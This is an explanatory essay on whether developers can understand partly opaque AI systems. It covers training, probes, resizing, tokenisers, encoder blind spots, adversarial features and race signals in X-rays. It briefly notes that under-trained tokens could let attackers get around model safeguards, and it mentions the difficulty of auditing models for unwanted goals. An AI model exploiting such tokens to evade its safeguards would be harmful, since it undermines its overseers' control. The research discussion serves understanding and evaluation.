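# Can a developer be sure it understands an AI whose perception and processing are partly opaque?

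## What a developer knows about a system it trained

An AI system usually consists of modules, which are parts with their own inputs and outputs. Programmers wrote some modules line by line. Others are neural networks, large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until they gave good results on example data. Companies that build AI products often train only a small share of the networks they use and download or buy the rest. The developer is whoever puts the modules together and is responsible for the result, even if other people made most of the parts.

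A process is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow the steps that matter to its result. Philosophers of science took up the subject in the 2000s, mostly in relation to computer simulations, and later extended the discussion to neural networks. Someone who cannot follow the steps needs other grounds for trusting the result and will have trouble predicting when it will be wrong.

### A driving assistant

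For example, a driving assistant might watch the road through a camera and answer the driver's questions. When the driver asks what colour the traffic light ahead is, the assistant answers "red". Five modules produce this answer from the light, and the developer obtained them in different ways.

- **Camera.** The developer chose it and received it with a data sheet. The manufacturer designed the sensor and whatever processing goes on inside the housing.
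- **Resizing code.** The camera delivers a bigger picture than the next module accepts, so the developer wrote a short program to shrink it. In the simplest version each new pixel is the average of a block of four old ones.
- **Vision encoder.** This is a trained network that turns an image into embeddings, lists of numbers that each stand for one patch of the picture. The developer picked it from several on offer and downloaded it.
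- **Connector.** This small network maps the encoder's output into the form that the language model accepts. The developer chose its shape, gathered the examples and trained it.
- **Language model.** The developer bought this one, and it produces the word "red". The supplier delivered a full copy, because the usual way of training the connector requires tracing errors back through the language model.

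The resizing code and the connector are both translation layers, which turn one module's output into something the next can accept. They are useful to compare because the developer made both.

### What training leaves behind

The connector's parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random. Most are weights, which set how strongly one internal value affects another. A unit in a network multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds the products and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. If the encoder's embeddings have 1,024 numbers each and the language model accepts lists of 4,096, even a single-layer connector has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about 4.2 million.

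Then come the examples: street photographs, each with a question and the right answer. For each one the training program takes the probability that the language model gives to the right word and turns it into a loss, a single number that grows as the answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability. If "red" is right and gets a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. A method called backpropagation works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

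*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. The developer repeats the step many thousands of times for the connector and leaves the encoder and the language model unchanged.

The goal of all this, as Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes it out, is to make the expected loss over a distribution *P* as small as possible, where *P* is the source of the training examples:

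*R*(*f*) = E[*L*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], with (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*

This formula covers only pictures from *P*. If the photographs include no traffic lights mounted sideways, the developer has not specified how the assistant should respond to such lights, but the assistant will still give some answer when shown one.

The developer specified the loss, the examples, the number of layers and the step size, but nobody specified the 4.2 million weights. Anyone with the file can read each weight exactly. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, call this a "numerically trivial" sort of transparency, since a person can inspect the weights but cannot survey them. Duede contrasts this with ordinary linear regression, where an analyst who predicts stopping distance from speed knows what the coefficient for speed stands for, because the analyst chose to include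 it. In a network, the developer knows that the inputs stand for pixels and the outputs for words, but direct inspection does not settle whether the units in between correspond to anything in the street. Duede notes that the units may well have such meanings, but that finding them takes theory or experiment. Some researchers claimed in 2026 that neurons are easier to read than the field had assumed.

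### Opaque to whom, and when

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about simulations. In 2009 he called a process epistemically opaque, relative to a person and a time, if the person does not know at that time all of its "epistemically relevant elements". San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the same process can therefore be opaque to someone on one day and clear on another. For example, the resizing code is opaque to an engineer in her first hour at the company, but not after she has read it.

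Humphreys also had a stronger notion, essential epistemic opacity, which doesn't refer to a particular time. A process is essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements of the process. He considered simulations essentially opaque because they involve too many computations, done too fast, for any human or group to reproduce. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and that essential opacity is the minimum that remains, because study reduces opacity only as far as the person's capacities allow.

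The number of calculations the trained connector performs does not settle whether it is essentially opaque. For a picture cut into 576 patches, it performs about 2.4 billion multiplications, which would take a person more than 76 years at one per second without sleep. Halving the width and height of a high-definition colour picture takes about 1.6 million averages, which nobody will do by hand either, but nobody finds the resizing code mysterious. Creel makes a related objection to Humphreys in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it perfectly well afterwards.

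How opaque the system is therefore depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, no human can ever know all the relevant elements of either of the developer's translation layers. Suppose instead that the developer wants to know whether the answer depends on the lit lamp's colour or its position. The two go together in nearly all the training pictures, because the red lamp is at the top of an upright traffic light. Research might be able to settle that question, in which case the connector is opaque only in the weaker sense, that is, for now. Humphreys's definition leaves the choice of relevant elements to whoever applies it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, also finds the definition too narrow, but grants that having too many computations does make simulations opaque.

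*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) ties opacity to the decision-maker or responsible agent, who cannot survey the steps from input to output "in a timely manner". This suits the developer's position, because a company that has to decide this spring whether to release an assistant cannot use an explanation that would take a research group two years to produce. It also fits with Creel's objection, which is only that understanding need not keep pace with the computation.

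### Three levels of transparency

Creel proposes asking separately about three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, which requires understanding how the code as written brings about the result, not just being able to read it. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including its hardware and input data. Creel notes that machine learning complicates the scheme because it involves at least two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that the learning produces.

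| | Which algorithm? | How does the code realise it? | What happened in this run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing code | Average each block of four pixels | The developer wrote the lines and can explain them | The developer can save the picture before and after |
| Training of the connector | Lower the loss step by step | Standard code, which the developer can explain | The developer can save the data order, the starting numbers and the machine's settings |
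| Trained connector | Weighted sums; what they achieve together is unknown | A few readable lines, plus 4.2 million weights whose contribution to "red" is unknown | The developer can save every number, without knowing what most of them stand for |

The encoder and the language model are like the trained connector, except that other companies did the training.

The last column is more useful than it may seem. Suppose the assistant answers "green" at a red light. If the developer saved the run, it can replay the same frame and may discover that a software update had swapped the red and blue colour channels. It would then have found the fault without knowing what algorithm the connector learned. Creel argues for keeping the levels apart for a similar reason. Partial transparency is often possible when full transparency is not, and it may be the part that the task needs.

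### What makers know

The belief that makers have a special understanding of what they make is old. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico stated the principle that the true and the made are interchangeable. He thought that people can prove theorems in geometry because they make its objects by defining them, and that only God fully knows nature because God made it. In his later *New Science*, Vico applied the principle to laws and institutions, which people made and can therefore hope to understand.

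The developer knows the connector less well than it knows the resizing code, although by Vico's rule it should know both equally well. The computer proof of the four colour theorem helps to show why. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing the problem to 1,834 cases and having a computer check them, which took over a month. No mathematician can go through that proof step by step. Duede and Davey hold that Appel and Haken nevertheless understood exactly what the program did, because it did what they would have done by hand, and at any point they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how.

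Duede and Davey then imagine replacing the program with a neural network that was trained on graphs that are and are not four-colourable and has a perfect record in tests. The mathematician could still say which graph the network was working on, but not how it was deciding. Both computations are too long to follow, but Appel and Haken still had maker's knowledge of theirs because they wrote its steps, whereas nobody writes the steps in a trained network.

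After training, then, the developer still knows the procedure. Duede and Davey consider the procedure transparent both as an algorithm and as code, and they note that students in a first machine learning course often have to write backpropagation themselves. But knowing the procedure does not give the developer an understanding of what it produced. With the same data, the same starting numbers and a machine that does its arithmetic in the same order, the developer could reproduce the connector weight for weight and understand it no better than before.

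Handwritten software can be opaque too. Creel's example is the climate model, which grows over the years as scientists add sub-models for clouds, ice or vegetation and patch them together with kludges, local fixes that have no basis in theory. The people who wrote such a model may no longer know what algorithm it amounts to. A developer also knows something about a learned connector from its training procedure, mostly where its gaps may be. For example, if all the training photographs came from cities with upright traffic lights, the developer knows that the connector may misread horizontal ones.

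### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" covers several abilities here, and it is possible to have one without the others.

- **Predicting** behaviour on familiar inputs: the developer can tell that the assistant will answer "red" to an ordinary photograph of a red light.
- **Explaining** it: the developer can tell why, for instance that the answer follows the lamp's colour and would not follow its position.
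- **Changing** it on purpose: the developer can make the assistant answer "amber" where it used to answer "yellow", and leave the rest alone.
- **Bounding** it on unfamiliar inputs: the developer can say what the assistant will never do, including in fog, at night or in front of a sideways light.

A developer can change or predict some of a system's behavior without being able to explain it. Developers can often change the wording of a system's answers by training it on a few hundred more examples, without knowing how the old wording came about. To predict how the system will respond to familiar inputs, they need only a good record of its past responses.

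For the resizing code, the developer has all four. The average of four numbers is never larger than the largest of them, so no new pixel can be brighter than the brightest pixel in its block. This holds for every possible picture. The developer could also calculate limits on the connector's output from its weights and the range of its inputs, but there is no obvious way to derive a guarantee about the word "red" from those limits.

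Being confident is also different from being certain. A developer is confident when its evidence makes an error unlikely, and certain when it has ruled the error out. Ten thousand right answers to familiar pictures are a good reason for confidence about the next familiar picture, and they rule out nothing. The argument about averages does rule something out, as mathematics. On the road even that comes down to confidence, because a memory chip can fail or a compiler can have a bug. Duede and Davey concede the same about the four colour theorem: Appel and Haken would have lost their justification on learning that the computer had malfunctioned. So certainty about a physical machine is too much to ask for any module, handwritten or learned, and the question worth asking is how confident the developer can be, and of which grade. (Humphreys thought that where opacity cannot be removed one should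 stop insisting on transparency and improve the model by trial and error, which Creel rejects.)

### What developers say of their own models

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn that "we do not ...". When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, its developers cannot tell at any precise level why it chose one word over another. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared training to growing a plant, where the gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

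Of the four grades, this admission concerns explaining and bounding. Amodei wrote that AI systems are not used in many high-stakes settings because developers "can't fully set the limits on their behavior". He did not deny that developers can predict a good deal of ordinary behaviour, and he reported successes in changing it. He was also arguing for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, which Anthropic invests in and hoped would give it a commercial advantage. Still, the admission is unflattering to the company's own product, which is a reason to take it at face value.

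*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 statement from the competitor OpenAI, describes training as a simpler and "less interpretable process" than the design of ordinary software. OpenAI tracks training by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and is the same kind of loss used in the connector's training. On OpenAI's main evaluation data, the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a recent model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. According to the essay, it was "not at all clear a priori" that such abilities would appear at those values. OpenAI expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. It can measure the progress of training to two decimal places without knowing what the training will produce. The essay proposes common limits on development until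 developers are better able to understand and monitor their models.

In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI companies do not fully understand their creations, and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman's remark is about AI's effects on the world, and could apply even to a system whose inner workings were fully understood. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, addressed the subject more directly when he wrote that auditing models for unwanted goals was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

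All of these people were talking about very large models. The driving assistant's connector is tiny by comparison, with 4.2 million weights, and the developer can probably understand it better, up to a point. But the connector's output is useful only as input to the bought language model, so an account of how the assistant arrives at "red" has to include that model too.

### Probes and interventions

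Researchers have two basic tools for studying a trained network. Both work on activations, the numbers the network computes internally for a given input.

A probe is a small model that someone trains to read a given fact from a network's activations. The developer could take 2,000 photographs of red and green lights, run them through the assistant and save the connector's output *h* for each. It would then fit a simple formula that turns *h* into a probability of "red":

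*p* = σ(*v* · *h* + *b*)

The probe learns the list of numbers *v* and the number *b*, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer then tests the probe on 500 new photographs. If it gets 490 right, something that correlates with the colour can be recovered from the connector's output, but this could be the position of the lit lamp. Even if it is the colour, the language model may not use it. A probe measures what is present in the activations and doesn't test whether that information affects the answer.

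A developer can test what an answer depends on by intervening, which means changing an input or an activation and observing what follows. For example, the developer could paint the lit top lamp green in a photograph of a red traffic light and ask again what colour the light is. If the assistant still answers "red", the answer does not depend on colour alone, and the lamp's position is the likely explanation.

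A trained network can identify an object by what often appears with it. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, a 2019 report on work with Google researchers, describes an image classifier that had to tell woks from frying pans. The researchers mapped what its internal units respond to, and the map suggested that the classifier took noodles as a sign of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of images of frying pans fooled it 45% of the time.

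Developers can also study a model's internals by changing its activations. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature (a property that the network represents internally) for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. According to Amodei, the resulting model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but much weaker evidence about how the model behaves when nobody has amplified the feature. The method also covers only the cases that someone thought to try.

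## What is kept and what is lost between the sensor and the encoder's output

### Resizing, normalising and cutting

Suppose the driving assistant's camera delivers photographs 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Their colours are already partly estimated, because most colour sensors measure only one of the three colours at each pixel, and software in the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. If the vision encoder accepts only pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, the resizing code has to shrink the width by a factor of 11.9 and the height by 8.9, so about 106 old pixels go into each new one. A traffic light 40 pixels wide and 100 high is easy to make out in the original. In the small picture it is 3.4 pixels wide and 11.2 high, and a red lamp that was 24 pixels across covers about four pixels.

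The small picture also looks squashed, because the original was wider than it was high. Developers can avoid this by shrinking the shorter side to 336 pixels and cropping both ends of the longer one. This leaves the light 4.5 pixels wide, but it removes an eighth of the scene on each side, which may include the light, since traffic lights often stand at the side of the road.

The code then normalises each colour value by dividing it by 255, subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread. The mean and spread are constants that come with the encoder. With a mean of 0.48 and a spread of 0.27, a red value of 200 becomes 1.13. This step loses no information, since anyone can reverse the calculation, but the constants must match the encoder. Another encoder may use 0.5 for both. If the developer switches from that encoder to the first and forgets to change the constants, the same pixel comes out as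 0.57 instead of 1.13, and the program gives no error message even though the new encoder is receiving pictures with about half the contrast of its training pictures.

The code then cuts the picture into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24, each 14 by 14 pixels. Cutting loses nothing either. If the traffic light falls between the cuts, it fits inside a single patch, and the lit lamp takes up about four of that patch's 196 pixels. A slight movement of the camera can split the light across two patches, with the red lamp in one and the green lamp in the one below.

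Of these steps, only shrinking and cropping lose information. How much shrinking loses depends on how the code computes each new pixel, a detail that is easy to miss. If the code averages, all 106 old pixels contribute to the new one. But some common resizing functions use only the four nearest old pixels, however much they shrink the picture. This makes no difference when the picture is halved, because those four pixels are the whole block. Here, though, the code uses only four of the 106 pixels. A dark pole five pixels wide then has about an even chance of falling between the sampled columns and vanishing, whereas averaging would have left a faint grey line.

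Both versions are short and correct, and both are called "bilinear" in popular software libraries. A developer can read every line and still not know that the assistant will miss thin poles, because that depends on the size of the pictures as well as the code. The title of *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) suggests that resizing has also surprised people who evaluate image generators.

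### How a tokeniser splits the question

The driver's question also passes through a fixed step before it reaches the language model. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The model then looks up the embedding for that number.

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single letters and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbours into a new token. If a tiny collection of text contains "red" six times, "bed" three times and "rod" once, the letters *e* and *d* appear together nine times, so "ed" becomes the first new token. The method then joins *r* and "ed" to make "red", followed by *b* and "ed" to make "bed". If it stops there, "rod" still consists of three tokens.

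The text can be rebuilt exactly from the numbers, so in that sense tokenising loses nothing. But when the driver types "red", the model receives one number and its embedding, and it can't tell from either that the word has three letters or begins with *r*. For "rod" it does receive the letters. The model can learn the spelling of words like "red" only indirectly, from texts that spell them out, which is why a model that writes fluently may miscount the times a letter occurs in a word.

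In the example, "ed" stays in the vocabulary even after "red" and "bed" are added and cover every use of it. A model trained on this text never receives "ed" as an input, so training never adjusts the embedding for "ed", and a user who types "ed" on its own gives the model meaningless numbers. Real vocabularies contain many such fragments. They also contain whole strings that were common in the text used to build the tokeniser but rare in the text used to train the model, because companies often build the tokeniser separately, from a smaller collection.

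*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these entries. If a token never occurs in the input, its embedding either stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so unusually short embeddings are suspicious. For models that use one table for both input and output, Land and Bartolo instead measured how close each entry was to entries known to be unused. They took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, prompted the model to repeat each token, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. On OLMo, a model with public training data, the suspicion score closely tracked how often each token occurred in training.

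The comparison of models that share a tokeniser is the most useful part for a developer. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J and Phi-2, which use the same vocabulary but learned from different text, had 200 and 103. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser came from the same dataset as the model, had only 10. Whether a vocabulary entry works therefore depends on how well the tokeniser's training text matches the model's, and the buyer of a model may not have seen either.

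Such tokens can make a model produce garbled or invented text, and Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use them to get around safeguards. The models they tested appeared between 2019 and 2024, so the counts are of little use to someone buying a model in 2026. But the first part of the check needs only the embedding table, which the developer of the driving assistant has because the supplier delivered a full copy. This is one of the few cases where looking at the weights directly is informative.

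### What contrastive training rewards

The vision encoder is a different matter, since nobody wrote its rules. OpenAI introduced a widely used type, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Two networks train side by side, one for images and one for text, and each produces a single embedding of length 1. The training program takes a batch of *N* pairs and asks, for each image, which of the *N* captions belongs to it. If *u*ᵢ is the embedding of image *i* and *v*ⱼ that of caption *j*, the loss for image *i* is

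*L*ᵢ = −log [ exp(*u*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ / τ) ]

The product *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ measures how well an image and a caption fit. It is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The fraction is the probability that the program assigns to the right caption, and τ is a small number that sets how strongly the program favors the best fit. The program adds the same loss in reverse, for matching each caption to its image. OpenAI's researchers found this method, called contrastive training, about four times as efficient as having the network predict the words of the caption.

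Suppose two photographs show the same wet crossing, one with a red light and one with a green light, and the captions in the batch mention the rain and a bus but no traffic light. The image affects the loss only through its embedding's products with the caption embeddings, so recording the light's colour does not reduce the loss. It may even increase it, because the embedding has a fixed length. If the right caption has a product of 0.30, a thousand wrong ones have 0.25, and τ is 0.01, the loss is about 2.05. If the encoder then uses a tenth of the embedding's squared length for the light's colour, in a direction at right angles to all the caption embeddings, every product shrinks by about 5%. The gap between right and wrong captions narrows from 0.050 to 0.047, and the loss rises to about 2.27.

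Contrastive training also works without captions. The program makes altered copies of each image, for instance by rotating it, and the network has to match copies of the same original. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) points out that what each image is matched with controls which inputs the network learns to treat as equivalent. An encoder trained on rotated copies tends to ignore rotation, which helps when recognising dogs but hurts when reading arrow signals. Training with captions tends to produce an encoder that ignores whatever differs between two pictures that fit the same caption.

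This explains why an encoder might drop the lamp's colour, but it doesn't prove that any encoder does. An encoder may keep the colour if it tends to appear with something that captions do mention, such as a queue of waiting cars. The training loss also applies to the one embedding that summarises the whole picture, while the driving assistant uses the 576 patch embeddings, which training shapes only indirectly. At 1,024 numbers each, the patch embeddings hold about 590,000 numbers, compared with about 339,000 in the picture, so they have plenty of room for detail. A developer therefore needs to test whether an encoder keeps a given detail.

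### Pictures that the encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes such a test. The researchers searched two large image collections for pairs to which CLIP gave nearly the same embedding (cosine similarity above 0.95) and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, gave clearly different ones (below 0.6). They chose 150 pairs, looked for the visible difference in each, and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether the dog faces left or right. A model earned a point only if it answered correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the vision-language models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and even GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 percentage points.

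The researchers then sorted the differences into nine kinds and had ten CLIP-type encoders match pairs of images to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each kind. For some of these encoders, the table gives the percentage of pairs each one matched correctly.

| Encoder | Input size | Colour and appearance | Orientation and direction | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's original (ViT-L-14) | 224 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
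| The same, for larger pictures | 336 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| SigLIP (ViT-SO-14) | 224 | 66.7 | 26.7 | 37.8 |
| DFN (ViT-H-14) | 224 | 66.7 | 20.0 | 39.3 |
| EVA02 (5 billion parameters) | 224 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

OpenAI's original CLIP was at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked pairs that it confuses. The other encoders' scores are also low, and they are better evidence because nobody selected the pairs against them. Larger encoders with more training data did better on colour and on the state of objects, but not much better on the other seven kinds. Larger pictures hardly helped. The 336-pixel version of CLIP got three of the 15 colour pairs right, while the 224-pixel version got eight, but 15 pairs are too few to conclude much from the difference.

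Vision-language models that use CLIP, such as LLaVA-1.5, tended to do badly on the same kinds of difference as CLIP itself, with a correlation above 0.7. This fits the idea that the errors start in the encoder, but the correlation rests on nine points, and some questions may be harder for everyone. An experiment with LLaVA gives stronger evidence. Mixing DINOv2's embeddings with CLIP's made the model better, up to a point, at the questions about these pairs, but worse at following instructions.

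The researchers call these pairs "CLIP-blind", which is too strong if taken literally. Two embeddings of length 1 with a dot product of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, compared with 1.41 for unrelated embeddings. The embeddings may still encode the difference between the pictures, and a later module might or might not detect it.

All these encoders date from 2021 to 2023, and the vision-language models of 2026 are far better, so the scores shouldn't be applied to newer models, though the search method can still be used. The developer could take a few hundred photographs of red lights, repaint the lamp green in each one and compute how far the embeddings move. If they move less than they do when a cloud passes, this encoder may not be reliably preserving the lamp's color in this kind of picture.

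### Patterns that people cannot see

Encoders can also pick up patterns that people miss. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no change but a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label but are invisible to people, and that the alteration changes these patterns to indicate a different label.

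They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful under the worst alteration δ from a permitted set:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training lowers its loss with any useful feature, robust or not.

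"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment designed to show that useful, non-robust features exist. The researchers took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled it with that class, so a photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

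A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. Here the new class followed from the old one by a fixed rule, so that, say, every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing, but the trained network got 43.7% right. On a selection of larger ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the random version and 64.4% with the fixed rule. Gabriel Goh showed that visible remnants could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, but with the fixed rule they would lower the score.

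Other papers dispute what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with patterns that people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if these patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that the second kind exists.

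Switching encoders may fix a weakness that is specific to one encoder's weights, but a weakness that comes from a pattern in the training data is likely to reappear in the next encoder that learns from similar pictures. Ilyas and colleagues give this as the reason the same altered image often fools several networks.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Signals of this kind can also be found in unaltered pictures. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary networks to predict, from an X-ray alone, the race that patients had reported to the hospital, a task that radiologists generally believe is impossible. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient from the group in question higher than a random patient from outside it. An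 AUC of 0.5 is chance. For X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including in tests on data from other hospitals.

The team tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the list of diagnosed diseases gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. When the team clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, networks still reached about 0.95. Networks also remained accurate when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

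The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to as little as 160 by 160 pixels, and it was better than chance even at 4 by 4. The race signal survives this averaging because it is spread over the whole picture, unlike a traffic light, which occupies one small spot and disappears. The signal also survived a filter that removes broad shapes and leaves fine texture. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that the filtered pictures no longer looked like X-rays, even to radiologists. It also reports that training on one ninth of the image at a time gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88 for the top three squares but only 0.60 for the bottom middle one, so the signal is widespread but not uniform.

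Gichoya and colleagues did not find the cause, and later work points mostly away from anatomy. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) asked whether the signal lies in how many pixels have each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that it partly does, since Burns's team could identify race from those counts alone, with all structure removed. They also report that *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) showed that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the picture, contribute a great deal. These settings can differ between patients at the same hospital, which would explain why using data from a single hospital did not remove the effect.

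*RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes the predictions largely to non-biological confounders. But it compared X-rays of White and Asian patients for which a network was more than 95% sure of the race, and these may be the pictures with the plainest cues. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from heart ultrasound was weaker, carried over poorly between institutions and seemed to rest on known confounders. Networks are good at finding such accidental cues. Dartmouth Health researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, with 73% accuracy for beer and 63% for beans, according to ZME Science. How impressive those figures are depends on how many of the patients abstained.

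For a developer who downloads an encoder, it matters more whether the output carries information, such as a patient's race, that nobody trained the encoder to detect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, fitted a probe to CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their reports, without race labels. On 480 images, the probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists were barely better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the radiologists were not. They might do better with similar training.

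In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed six encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs. The probes could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Training on everyday photographs does not reward an encoder for keeping a signal peculiar to X-rays, yet much of that signal remained. The argument about contrastive training therefore has limits in this direction too, and a developer cannot infer from the training task that a signal is absent.

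An embedding can encode race without the diagnosis depending on it. Kim and colleagues removed the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from race, then retrained the classifier that reads medical findings from the embedding. Its AUC fell by 0.0015 on average. Doing the same for heart failure, which was harder to read from the embeddings than race, lowered the AUC by 0.018. Yang and colleagues had suggested that encoded demographics could explain why CheXzero missed disease more often in Black patients and in women. Kim and colleagues' result makes that less likely for race but doesn't rule it out, because a more flexible probe could still recover race from the cleaned embeddings with an AUC of 0.91. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a study of 117 chest X-ray models on encoders that include the newer DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, traces the differences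 to the shared decision threshold, the score above which a model reports a finding for any patient. If one group's scores run slightly lower, a shared threshold misses more of its patients even when the model ranks them perfectly.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to weaken the race signal with handwritten steps before the encoder. Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered the race AUC on another hospital's images from 0.623 to 0.593 and left the accuracy of diagnosis almost unchanged. (Their figures start lower than the others because they probed a network trained for diagnosis and took several precautions against bias from the start.) Blacking out everything but the lungs lowered the race AUC further, to 0.566. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, going from 0.764 to 0.759. At the other hospital it fell from 0.742 to 0.696,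 which nobody could have learned from reading the masking code.

### What looking at the picture can settle

The original photograph shows a developer what the camera delivered, but to see what the encoder received, the developer has to save the numbers after the last fixed step and display those. If cropping has removed the light at the kerb, this will be obvious when the small picture is enlarged. Wrong normalising constants may not be visible, because the display program has to undo the normalising first. If it uses the same wrong constants, the two errors cancel and the picture looks correct.

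If the lamp in the small picture is too blurred for the developer to tell its colour, the developer has reason to doubt the assistant's answer. But the picture may still contain the colour information, since networks predicted race from filtered X-rays in which radiologists could recognise nothing. And even if the developer can see the colour clearly, the encoder's output may barely reflect it, as with the pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

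The fixed steps allow a stricter test that does not depend on anyone's eyesight. If the resizing code turns two photographs into exactly the same numbers, no later step can tell them apart by the picture, whatever the encoder has learned. With the version that reads four pixels out of 106, the developer can change any of the other 102 without changing the encoder's input. Firm limits on behaviour are rare in systems with learned parts, and this one follows from a few lines of code. But the test only shows what the assistant cannot distinguish, and most pairs of photographs that matter on the road will differ at least slightly after resizing.

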